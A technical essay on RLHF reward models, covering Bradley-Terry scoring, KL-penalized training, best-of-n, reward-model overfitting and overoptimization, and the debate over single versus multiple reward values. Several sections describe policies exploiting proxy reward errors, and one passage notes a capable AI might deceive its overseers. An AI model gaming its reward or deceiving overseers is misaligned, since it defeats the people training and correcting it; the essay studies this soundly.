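# Reward model overfitting and the limits of a single reward value

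## How a reward model turns comparisons into one number

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model's initial training teaches it to continue text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, but nothing in that training makes it answer questions helpfully. Although nobody can write down a formula for "helpful", people can judge fairly quickly which of two answers is better. RLHF uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. That number then guides the training of the language model.

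Researchers disagree about whether a single reward value is enough. In *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) grant that single-value reward models already work well in many systems, but note that such a model may overfit its feedback data, miss some aspects of what people prefer, or fail to give a proper signal about the parts of a long response. Judging these problems requires knowing where the number comes from and how training uses it.

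### From a preference pair to a score

The usual recipe comes from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI presented in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three stages. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of roughly 33,000 prompts. Each ranking contained between six pairs (for four responses) and 36 pairs (for nine), and the reward model learned from these comparisons. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model in this stage the policy, meaning a rule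 for producing responses.

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking which one an annotator preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the reader should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the longer response, perhaps for the name, the caution, or the fuller answer, but the label does not record the reason.

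Labels are also noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. So the reward model needs a rule that ties scores to chances, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of preferring A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as e raised to a score r, which can be any number, positive or negative, the rule becomes

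P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The reward model's prediction of which response a person will prefer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose it gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^−1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A about 73% of the time.

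Training needs a penalty for bad predictions, and the standard loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label it actually got:

loss = −log P(preferred response beats rejected response).

If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.27, the loss is about 1.31. Two equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 with either choice. Each training step raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected one in proportion to the probability the model gave the choice the annotator didn't make, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The adjustment shrinks as the preferred score rises further above the rejected one, but it never quite reaches zero, which is one reason this loss can overfit.

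Adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference at 1, so the predicted chance is still 73% and the loss is the same. Each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and a poem and a piece of tax advice that both score 1.2 may not be equally good. Teams set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero, and Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did the same with human-written summaries. The size of the difference does affect the prediction, and a difference of 2 instead of 1 would mean an 88% chance.

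All this assumes that a single score per response can account for people's choices, but some sets of preferences fit no such score. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", which seems about right.

### One score for the whole response

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. As it reads the prompt and response from left to right, it computes a list of numbers at each token, called the hidden state (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA). In an ordinary language model, the last layer converts this list into a prediction of the next token. To make a reward model, engineers replace that layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds the results to produce a single number.

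*Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, shows that the standard implementation takes this number only from the last token of the response, which is often a special end-of-text marker. This makes sense because, in a model that processes text from left to right, only the hidden state at the last position can draw on the whole text.

The number applies to the whole response. Stiennon and colleagues note that their reward model gave rewards only for entire summaries, not for intermediate steps. In InstructGPT, too, the episode ended after the policy wrote a response and received one reward. A single false sentence in a 400-word answer may well lower the score, but the score does not show which sentence is false.

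### Training the policy against the score

The obvious next step would be to train the policy for the highest average score. That goes wrong, because the reward model has only seen certain kinds of responses, and its scores for very different ones can be close to worthless. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood after the imitation stage:

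average score − β × KL(policy, reference).

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, take responses the policy writes, divide the policy's probability of each by the reference's probability, take the logarithm, and average the results. It is zero when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms, KL is measured in nats, and the constant β sets the penalty per nat. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

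*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to this objective. Under the best policy, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose only our two responses were possible and the reference gave each a 50% chance. The best policy would write A 73% of the time with β = 1 and 88% of the time with β = 0.5. Adding 100 to both scores multiplies both terms by the same factor, which the rescaling removes, so the free constant has no effect here either.

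There is a simpler way to use a reward model, with no training of the policy at all. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. It has a KL divergence too, since picking winners changes which responses come out, and Stiennon and colleagues give the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 405 the logarithm is about 6 and the fraction is about 1, so choosing the best of 405 responses moves about 5 nats from the starting model. Reaching 10 nats takes roughly 60,000 responses.

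Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that can give only two answers, each half the time. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula is close when the n responses are very unlikely to include duplicates, as one would expect with long free-form answers, but it can be far off for short ones.

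### Overfitting and overoptimization

The literature often conflates two failures, overfitting and overoptimization. Overfitting happens while the reward model is training. The model fits its training comparisons in ways that do not hold for new ones, so its accuracy rises on the training comparisons and falls on held-out ones. Overoptimization happens later, while the policy is being trained, or best-of-n is selecting responses, against a fixed reward model. The score keeps rising while true quality stalls or drops.

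Stiennon and colleagues observed overoptimization early. They trained policies against one reward model with increasing optimization pressure and asked people to judge the summaries. Light pressure improved the summaries, but under heavy pressure the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference. Yet in the caption for this result, they write that the process "eventually overfits". Jiang and colleagues similarly list a method by Coste and colleagues under "mitigating overfitting", although Coste's paper has "overoptimization" in its title.

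Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization by what the two diverging numbers measure. In overfitting, they measure the same task on different data. In overoptimization, the policy does get better at the task it was set, but that task was not quite the right one. This distinction is useful but a little too neat, because a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar responses has also failed to generalize. Held-out comparisons will not reveal that failure, because they come from the same kind of responses as the training comparisons, and the policy now produces other kinds. A reward model can therefore do well on held-out comparisons and still be a poor optimization target, though an overfitted one will normally be worse.

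Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of responses at every stage of training, and paying people to judge that many responses is very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team held back a tenth of the pairs and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, and tracked the gold score throughout.

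The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. The team chose this form using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. More comparisons and larger proxies gave better gold scores. In these experiments, the KL penalty acted much like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

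Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to the policy producing responses outside the range on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise that happens to be high, so only half of the apparent gain is real, but the gold score still rises.

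*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same design at larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n up to 8,192. The aim was to find how far one can safely optimize against a proxy with a given amount of data. In the paper's theory, the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times the data adds only about 2.3 nats. The best achievable gold gain grows with the square root of that logarithm. The measured peaks fit this prediction very well (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels), though a plain logarithm fits that proxy almost as well, at 0.990.

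Gao and colleagues point out, however, that a design with a gold reward model measures only the gap between the proxy and the labels, not any gap between the labels and what people want. The proxy and gold models may also share mistakes because they are similar.

### What "multi-value" can mean

Jiang and colleagues contrast single-value reward models with multi-value ones. They count ensembles, scores per aspect and scores per segment as multi-value, although these are quite different, and also include some exploratory work that represents preferences as vectors instead of scores.

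An ensemble is a set of reward models that all estimate the same quantity, the overall quality of a response. The models differ because each was trained on a different random part of the data or started from different random weights. The combined score might be the average or the lowest of their scores. If four models give a response 1.1, 1.3, 1.2 and −0.8, at least one is wrong, so the spread is a sign of error.

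Scores for separate aspects of a response estimate different quantities. Safe RLHF, one of the systems in the survey, has one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A response can be very helpful and quite harmful, so a high score from one model and a low score from the other can both be correct. Averaging them would settle a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness rather than cancel noise, and somebody has to choose the weights.

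Scores for each segment show where a response is strong or weak. A segment can be a sentence, a token or a step of reasoning. For example, Lightman and colleagues trained a reward model to judge whether each step in a mathematical solution is correct. Such scores are relevant to credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a response led to its reward.

One system can combine scores for segments of a response with a score for the whole response. Wu and colleagues trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The relevance and factuality models score segments, and the completeness model gives a single number for the whole response.

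## The case for several values and the case for one

The case for several values starts from how little a preference pair records. Jiang and colleagues describe comparisons as easy to collect but low in information, because they leave out how strong a preference is and the reasons for it. A reward model has to infer those reasons from many examples, and it then combines them into one number.

Jiang and colleagues state the three alleged failures in one sentence without explaining them, but the reasoning is easy to infer. Labels with so little information fit many rules equally well, so the model may learn to reward length when annotators wanted completeness (overfitting). A helpful but dangerous answer and a harmless but useless one can get the same score, which doesn't show what the policy needs to fix (missed aspects). A single score for a long answer also doesn't show which part needs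 work (poor signals for segments).

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment from the Perspective of Reward Design*, list the same three failures in nearly the same words and with the same five citations. They credit Jiang and colleagues with the division into single-value and multi-value models, so this is probably the same claim repeated, not a second finding. Their reference list also names one author as "Doe, J." and gives another paper the page range 12345–12356, which look like leftover placeholders.

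### Checking the five citations

Two of the five works come from the AI company Anthropic. Bai and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless using human comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model that followed written principles. The other three are 2023 papers by Coste, Wu and Lightman, each with colleagues. The surveys cite all five works for the whole sentence, so the table uses Jiang and colleagues' later lists to match works to failures.

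| Work | Alleged failure | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues (2022) | Missed aspects | How well reward models predict people's choices after training on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both, and how people rate the resulting assistants |
| *Constitutional AI* (2022) | Missed aspects | How people rate assistants for helpfulness and harmlessness when a language model supplies the harmlessness labels |
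| Wu and colleagues (2023) | Missed aspects, poor signals for segments | Quality of long answers after training with separate rewards or with one overall reward |
| Lightman and colleagues (2023) | Poor signals for segments | How often a reward model picks a correct solution to a maths problem, given labels for each step or only for the final answer |
| Coste and colleagues (2023) | Overfitting | Gold reward of responses optimized against one proxy reward model or several |

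Coste and colleagues measured overoptimization, so their results are poor evidence about overfitting. If their ensemble helps, that suggests a single estimate of overall quality is unreliable, but not that overall quality is the wrong thing to estimate.

Jiang and colleagues write that *Constitutional AI* and Safe RLHF "use two separate reward models" for helpfulness and harmlessness, but this is true only of Safe RLHF. *Constitutional AI* describes one hybrid preference model, which learned from human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. The two sources of labels may explain the mistake. Because of it, the survey counts a system trained with a single reward value as a multi-value system.

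Bai and colleagues found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. If someone asks how to make a weapon, for example, no answer can be best on both counts. Scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately would make this conflict visible but wouldn't remove it.

The methods in Wu's and Lightman's papers are better suited to the failures they address, but both teams changed the labels they collected as well as the scores they produced, so it is hard to tell which change helped. Jiang and colleagues discuss Wu's relevance and factuality models and Lightman's step model under both single-value and multi-value models. This is understandable, since each model gives one number for whatever it scores, but it shows how blurry the line between the two categories is. None of the five works shows that splitting one score into several kinds of score, with nothing else changed, fixes any of the failures.

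### Training needs one ordering

The simplest argument for a single value is that training needs one anyway. Best-of-n sampling has to keep one response, and reinforcement learning has to make each response more likely or less likely. Suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, and response B scores 0.6 and 0.8. These scores alone don't settle which response to prefer. Equal weights favour B, while weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness favour A. Somebody has to choose a rule for combining the scores, and that rule gives one number. Lightman and colleagues also combined scores into one number when they multiplied the scores for individual steps to rank whole solutions.

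One could avoid choosing between aspects by preferring a response only when it wins on all of them, but this leaves very little to learn from as the number of aspects grows. If the aspects are independent, one of two random responses beats the other on every aspect half the time when there are two aspects, but only one time in 16 when there are five.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) combines a basic reward and a finer signal into one number for search agents, which are language models that look things up before they answer. The basic reward is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answer matches a reference answer. A second score, also from 0 to 1, tracks the agent's progress in retrieving what it needs. The team adds a quarter of this score to the first, so an answer with an F1 of 1 always outranks one with an F1 of 0. But the bonus can reverse the ranking when the F1 scores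 are closer. An F1 of 0.6 with full retrieval progress earns 0.85, more than an F1 of 0.8 with no progress. Before choosing a quarter, the team tried several weights on saved attempts and counted such reversals among 2,617 pairs.

The bonus also helps when every attempt scores equally badly on the basic reward. The team compared attempts in groups of five, and if all five have an F1 of zero, the basic reward can't rank them. With the bonus, the attempts that got further in their search score higher. Either side could cite this design, since the second score adds information and training still uses one number.

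Jiang and colleagues note that comparisons are also easier to collect than absolute scores, since people find it natural to say which of two answers is better. A comparison carries at most one bit of information, but people can rank several responses about as easily, and a full ranking of nine carries up to 18 bits.

A single-value model can also use richer labels to learn something about the strength of preferences. For Llama 2, Meta's annotators recorded how much better the preferred answer was. The training loss subtracted a margin from the difference in scores, and a larger margin for stronger preferences pushed those scores further apart. In the earlier example, where A scored one point more than B and the annotator chose A, the loss was 0.31. A margin of 1 would cancel A's lead and raise the loss to 0.69, so training would keep pushing the scores apart.

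### What the utility theorem allows

It may seem that one number can't hold goods as different as safety and usefulness. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s gives the exact conditions under which it can. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply it to reinforcement learning. The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with probabilities attached. A policy is a lottery over responses. The theorem has four axioms:

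- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other (they may tie).
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

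A utility function exists if and only if preferences satisfy all four conditions. It gives each outcome a number such that the preferred lottery always has the higher average.

In outline, the proof compares each response with gambles between the best possible response and the worst. For any response X, continuity guarantees a probability p at which X is exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of the best response and 1 − p of the worst. This p is X's utility. If X has a utility of 0.7 and Y has 0.3, independence lets us replace each with its gamble, so a coin flip between X and Y is as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of the best response and a 50% chance of the worst. The coin flip therefore has a utility of 0.5, the average of 0.7 and 0.3.

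The axioms don't require the goods to be similar. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its designer's preferences obey the axioms, one number can represent them, and that number can depend on the three goods in any way, not just as a weighted sum.

Some people reject completeness. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some philosophers consider values such as happiness and justice incomparable rather than equal. A small improvement to one of two tied options should make it the better one, but may not if the options are incomparable. A reward function cannot represent this difference. Abel and colleagues ask researchers to know what single rewards rule out, but not to give them up. In RLHF, annotators often can't report incomparability in the first place, because the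 form makes them choose.

Independence is harder to defend when a goal includes a limit, as Bowling and colleagues show with an abstract example. In a version for language models, a company wants the most helpful policy that gives harmful answers at most 10% of the time. Policy A is never harmful and averages 5 for helpfulness. Policy B averages 8 but is harmful 20% of the time, so the company prefers A. Suppose the company then mixes each policy half and half with a third that refuses every request, is never harmful and scores 0 for helpfulness. The B mixture is harmful exactly 10% of the time, which meets the limit, and it averages 4 for helpfulness against 2.5 for the A mixture. The company now prefers the B mixture. No single score per response can produce this reversal, because averaging both policies with the same refusals can't change which average is higher.

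One can blame either the single score or the goal for this. The goal is a little strange, because it makes a policy desirable only after someone mixes in refusals. But companies and regulators do set limits of this kind, and Safe RLHF sets one on harm.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that a single reward can't express most goals with several objectives, most risk-sensitive goals, or most goals about what could happen as well as what does. Their result covers rewards that depend only on the latest step, so it doesn't automatically apply to a reward model that reads a whole response. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that multi-dimensional rewards, which use several numbers, can't express every goal either.

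The more serious doubt is practical. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) grant that the theorem justifies using one reward function for coherent preferences, but they question whether human feedback meets its conditions. People's preferences drift, and their choices depend on how a screen presents the options. An annotator's standards may also shift over a long series of labels. A feedback dataset also combines the preferences of many people. Lambert and colleagues report that reward models agree with people only about 60% to 75% of the time, and suspect that some of the disagreement reflects real differences between users.

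### "Reward is enough" and the reply

The dispute about single rewards extends to intelligence in general. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still needs to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. Their main example from AI is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned to play strong Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero before the end of each game. They add that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and treat learning with several objectives as a special case.

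Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agree in *Scalar reward is not enough* that one reward can produce knowledge, imitation and the basic use of language. But they think that most real tasks involve conflicting objectives, and that a single reward handles these badly.

One objection to using a single value is that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose three responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for helpfulness and harmlessness, each out of 1. If the weights add up to one, the larger weight is at least 0.5, so one of the two extreme responses always beats the compromise, which scores 0.4. This is correct, but the problem is specific to weighted sums. Scoring each response by the lower of its two scores also produces a single number, and it gives 0, 0 and 0.4, so the compromise wins. A reward model that reads the whole response can in principle learn a rule like that from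 overall comparisons.

Another argument for several values is that no single number can represent a strict order of priority, such as "safety first, and helpfulness only to break ties". This is true if safety and helpfulness both vary continuously. Each level of safety would need its own stretch of the number line to hold all the levels of helpfulness, and these stretches couldn't overlap. Each stretch would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more levels of safety than there are fractions. A single number does work on a finite scale. If annotators rate both goods in whole numbers from 1 to 5, ten times the safety rating plus the helpfulness rating gives exactly the right order. Strict priority also breaks the continuity axiom, because it means that no gain in helpfulness could ever justify the slightest risk to safety, which few people who ask for "safety first" intend.

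Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no fixed exchange rate between drives could work, because an animal must respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours, and the value of food relative to water changes with thirst. This argument has a similar limit, since a single score doesn't need a fixed rate. A reward model takes the prompt as input along with the response, so it can give brevity a lot of weight for a yes-or-no question and hardly any for a request for a detailed report.

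A stronger argument for several values is that goals change. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately when priorities change. Likewise, if a company decides that safety should count for more, it can change the weight on a separate safety score. If its reward model learned only overall preferences, the company may have to collect new comparisons. Separate scores also make it easier to see why a system made a bad choice.

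Vamplew and colleagues raise a safety concern about an example that Silver and colleagues present favorably. In the example, an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble might learn to quarry stone, recruit helpers and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They want explicit objectives for safety and ethics that people can review and adjust, though they concede that a very capable system might deceive its overseers anyway.

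Neither paper settles much about reward models. Silver and colleagues ask which abilities would emerge from maximizing a given reward, and in a footnote they separate this question from the older claim that rewards can express every goal. Their best example, Go, also has a correct reward, because the rules determine who won. A reward model's score is an estimate of what people want, and a policy can exploit the errors in that estimate whether there is one score or several.

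### What the disagreement turns on

The arguments so far give little reason to think that having a single output causes overfitting. Labels would be just as noisy with five outputs, and separate aspects need their own labels, which can leave fewer for each. Using several models of overall quality might still help by averaging out their errors, but they would all estimate the same value.

A single score can't represent people's preferences if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Even without cycles, a score can misdescribe a divided population. Suppose 60% of annotators always want the short answer and 40% always want the detailed one. The Bradley-Terry model scores the short answer about 0.4 points higher, which describes a mild preference for brevity that none of these annotators has.

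Combining the aspects can bring the original problem back. If training uses the average of a helpfulness score and a safety score, the policy can raise that average by exploiting errors in either one. Separate scores also move the trade-off from annotators to developers. Annotators making overall comparisons weigh the aspects each time they choose, usually without saying how. Weights set by developers are more transparent but not necessarily closer to what users want.

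Finer rewards may add information, although in theory a good overall score already contains a reward for every step. Bowling and colleagues note that one can define a step's reward as the utility after it minus the utility before it. If an unfinished answer scores 0.5 after two sentences and 0.2 after the third, the third sentence earned −0.3. But reward models usually learn from complete responses, and their scores for unfinished ones may mean very little. If so, a person who marks the third sentence as false supplies information that the overall score doesn't contain.

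## Why reward models overfit their comparison data

The InstructGPT team trained its reward model for only one epoch (one full pass through the training data) because further epochs clearly worsened the loss on held-out comparisons. An appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that "multiple epochs quickly overfit the model to the training data", while changing the learning rate (the size of each training step) by up to 50% made little difference.

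The team's reward model overfit even within a single epoch. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the model trained on the same response at up to eight separate points and overfit as if it had been through the data several times. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step fixed this, and held-out accuracy and loss improved a lot. So the overfitting seems to come from repeated updates on the same text.

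### The one-epoch rule today

Most recent recipes still stop after one epoch. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, tested longer schedules for its 72-billion-parameter reward model, but one epoch gave the best results. *RLBFF* (2025) takes it as known that Bradley-Terry models overfit after more than one epoch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for engineers, also recommends one epoch and adds that held-out accuracy above about 75% is often a bad sign, because the model may have learned quirks of the annotation.

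The rule is looser for other kinds of reward model and for small datasets. *RLBFF* trained its generative reward models, which write their judgments as text, for three epochs. *OSReward* (2026) also trained a generative judge for computer-use agents for three epochs, but kept the version from the end of the first because performance levelled off after that. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) had only 1,130 examples. It allowed up to three epochs, stopped early if the held-out loss no longer improved, and kept the version with the lowest loss.

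The best evidence against a strict one-epoch rule comes from *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models. It compares 120 Bradley-Terry models trained for one, two or three epochs, with several learning rates, base models and datasets. In eight of the 18 combinations of base model and training data, the model with the highest benchmark score had trained for two epochs. Some models trained for more than one epoch also worked well for training a policy. Because the comparison counts only the best model in each combination, it shows that a second epoch can help with the right settings, but not that it usually does.

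Some of this disagreement may come from what people measure. Suppose a reward model picks the response people prefer 73% of the time and always scores its choice one point above the other response. Its average loss is about 0.58. If further training stretches every lead to five points without changing the model's choices, a benchmark that counts correct choices would show no change. But the average loss would rise to about 1.36, because the loss on each mistake rises from about 1.3 to 5. That is worse than scoring both responses equally, which gives a loss of 0.69.

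Overconfidence can still harm the policy. Multiplying every score by five has the same effect as dividing β, the weight of the KL penalty, by five, and lets the policy move much further from its starting point.

A higher held-out loss doesn't always mean a worse model. The InstructGPT team trained its imitation models for 16 epochs, even though they overfit by this measure after one, because both human ratings and reward-model scores kept improving. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) reports that small differences in reward models' held-out loss did not predict which ones a policy would exploit.

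### One misleading comparison among a thousand

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) offers an explanation, which readers can work through by hand, of why training on the same comparison twice would do harm. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, options 1, 2 and 3, with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so people prefer option 1 to either of the others 73% of the time. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2, but only one of options 1 and 3.

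Option 1 should win about 731 of the 1,000 comparisons with option 2. The best-fitting gap between their scores is then the logarithm of 731/269, which equals the true gap of 1.0. Chance would typically shift this estimate by only about 0.07.

Option 3, however, appears in only one comparison, which it has a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, the loss on that comparison is 0.31 when the reward model gives option 3 a one-point lead over option 1, 0.007 with a five-point lead, and 0.00005 with a ten-point lead. A larger lead always lowers the loss slightly, and no other comparison limits option 3's score. If training continues until the loss is as low as possible, the lead grows without limit. A policy trained against these scores then chooses option 3, whose true score is 0, so the reward model's overfitting leads directly to overoptimization of the policy.

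In the other 73% of cases, option 1 wins and the gap still grows without limit, now in the right direction. The reward model is far too confident, but the policy makes the right choice.

Zhu and colleagues prove this as a theorem. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted model's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true scores by an arbitrarily large amount. Each comparison in this problem has a 1/n chance of being between options 1 and 3, and is otherwise between options 1 and 2. The chance of getting exactly one comparison with option 3 is at least 0.36, and the chance that option 3 wins it is at least 0.26. Multiplying these gives the 0.09. The 27% in the example is higher because the example already includes exactly one such comparison.

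The theorem makes the strong assumptions that scores are unbounded and that training minimizes the loss completely. Real training never gets that far, because the gradient that widens the gap between two scores shrinks as the gap grows. If each option has its own freely adjustable score, each additional point of gap takes roughly 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. The theorem also assumes that the rare comparison gets rarer as the dataset grows. If the mix of comparisons stays fixed, the fitted scores approach the true ones with enough data.

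It would also take many such rare pairs, not just one, to produce the rise in held-out loss that the InstructGPT team saw. If option 3 had a false lead of ten points, the loss on a new comparison between options 1 and 3 would average about 7.3. But only about one comparison in a thousand is of this kind, so the average loss over all comparisons would rise by less than 0.01.

In real datasets, most responses appear under a single prompt and in only a few comparisons, so nearly every response is as rare as option 3. The scores stay sensible because a neural network computes them from features that many responses share, instead of giving each response its own separate score. The sparse part of the data is then some rare combination of features, such as legal advice in Welsh.

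### Why stopping early helps, and a way to train for longer

The same example shows why a single epoch works fairly well. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, one training step on the whole dataset makes each option's score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the unlucky case above, option 1 has 731 wins and 270 losses, a difference of 461. The difference is −462 for option 2 and 1 for option 3, which has its one lucky win, so option 1 correctly ranks first. A real epoch has hundreds of steps, but it also uses each comparison only once.

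Stopping early is cautious, but it favors responses with a long record over better ones with a short record. An option that won 9 of its 10 comparisons would get 8 points, while one that won 550 of 1,000 would get 100. This may be worth accepting when a policy is going to search for whatever scores highest, but stopping early also leaves the common comparisons underfitted.

Zhu and colleagues propose iterative data smoothing so that training can go on for longer. Every comparison starts with a label of 1 for the response that won, and each epoch then has two steps:

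1. Update the reward model on the current labels.
2. Move each label part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − s) × old label + s × predicted probability that the winner wins.

The constant s sets how fast the labels change. With a label of 0.8, the model trains as if the winner had won 80% of the time.

In their experiments with language models, Zhu and colleagues set s to 0.7. The label then moves from 1 to 0.93 if the model gives the recorded winner a 90% chance after the first epoch, to 0.65 if it gives 50%, and to 0.44 if it gives 20%. In the last case, the next epoch trains the model slightly in favor of the loser. This helps if the annotator made a mistake, but does harm if the annotator was right and the comparison was an exception to a rule the model had learned too well.

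In the three-option example, the 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2 change the scores quickly, before their labels have moved much towards 0.5. The lone comparison with option 3 hardly changes the scores, so its label drifts towards 0.5 and stops pushing the scores apart. This only works if s is in the right range, and only for a limited time. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the process runs until nothing changes, every label ends at 0.5 and all the scores are equal, so this method needs a stopping point too. They also devised a version without this flaw, but it did worse in early experiments and overfit.

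The main version did well in their tests. On simulated data with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 options, standard training overfit while the loss with smoothing kept falling, although they ran only one random seed. They then trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, labeled by a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model. Standard training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the models trained with smoothing kept improving.

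For each method, a policy was trained against the reward model with the lowest held-out loss. The policy's gold score began falling within a few thousand steps with the standard reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one. Since the standard model already had the benefit of early stopping, smoothing seems to provide a further benefit. On a second dataset, of summaries, the two methods differed little in held-out accuracy, but the policies still differed clearly.

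These tests suit the method, though, because the labels came from a Bradley-Terry model. Every wrong label was therefore a random error, which smoothing is good at removing. Human annotators can also make the same mistake repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues call poor handling of rare comparisons the "root cause" of overfitting in their introduction, but they concede in their conclusion that bias may also contribute.

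### What reward models memorize

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) examines what reward models pick up from human labels by comparing a model's predictions for a pair it trained on with its predictions when that pair was left out. The paper uses two public datasets. PRISM has 57,900 preference pairs. About 1,400 people from 38 countries wrote the prompts and scored answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. The part of the COMMUNITY dataset used in the paper has 137,000 pairs from about 770 English-speaking people in India and the United States, who chose the best of four answers, all from one model.

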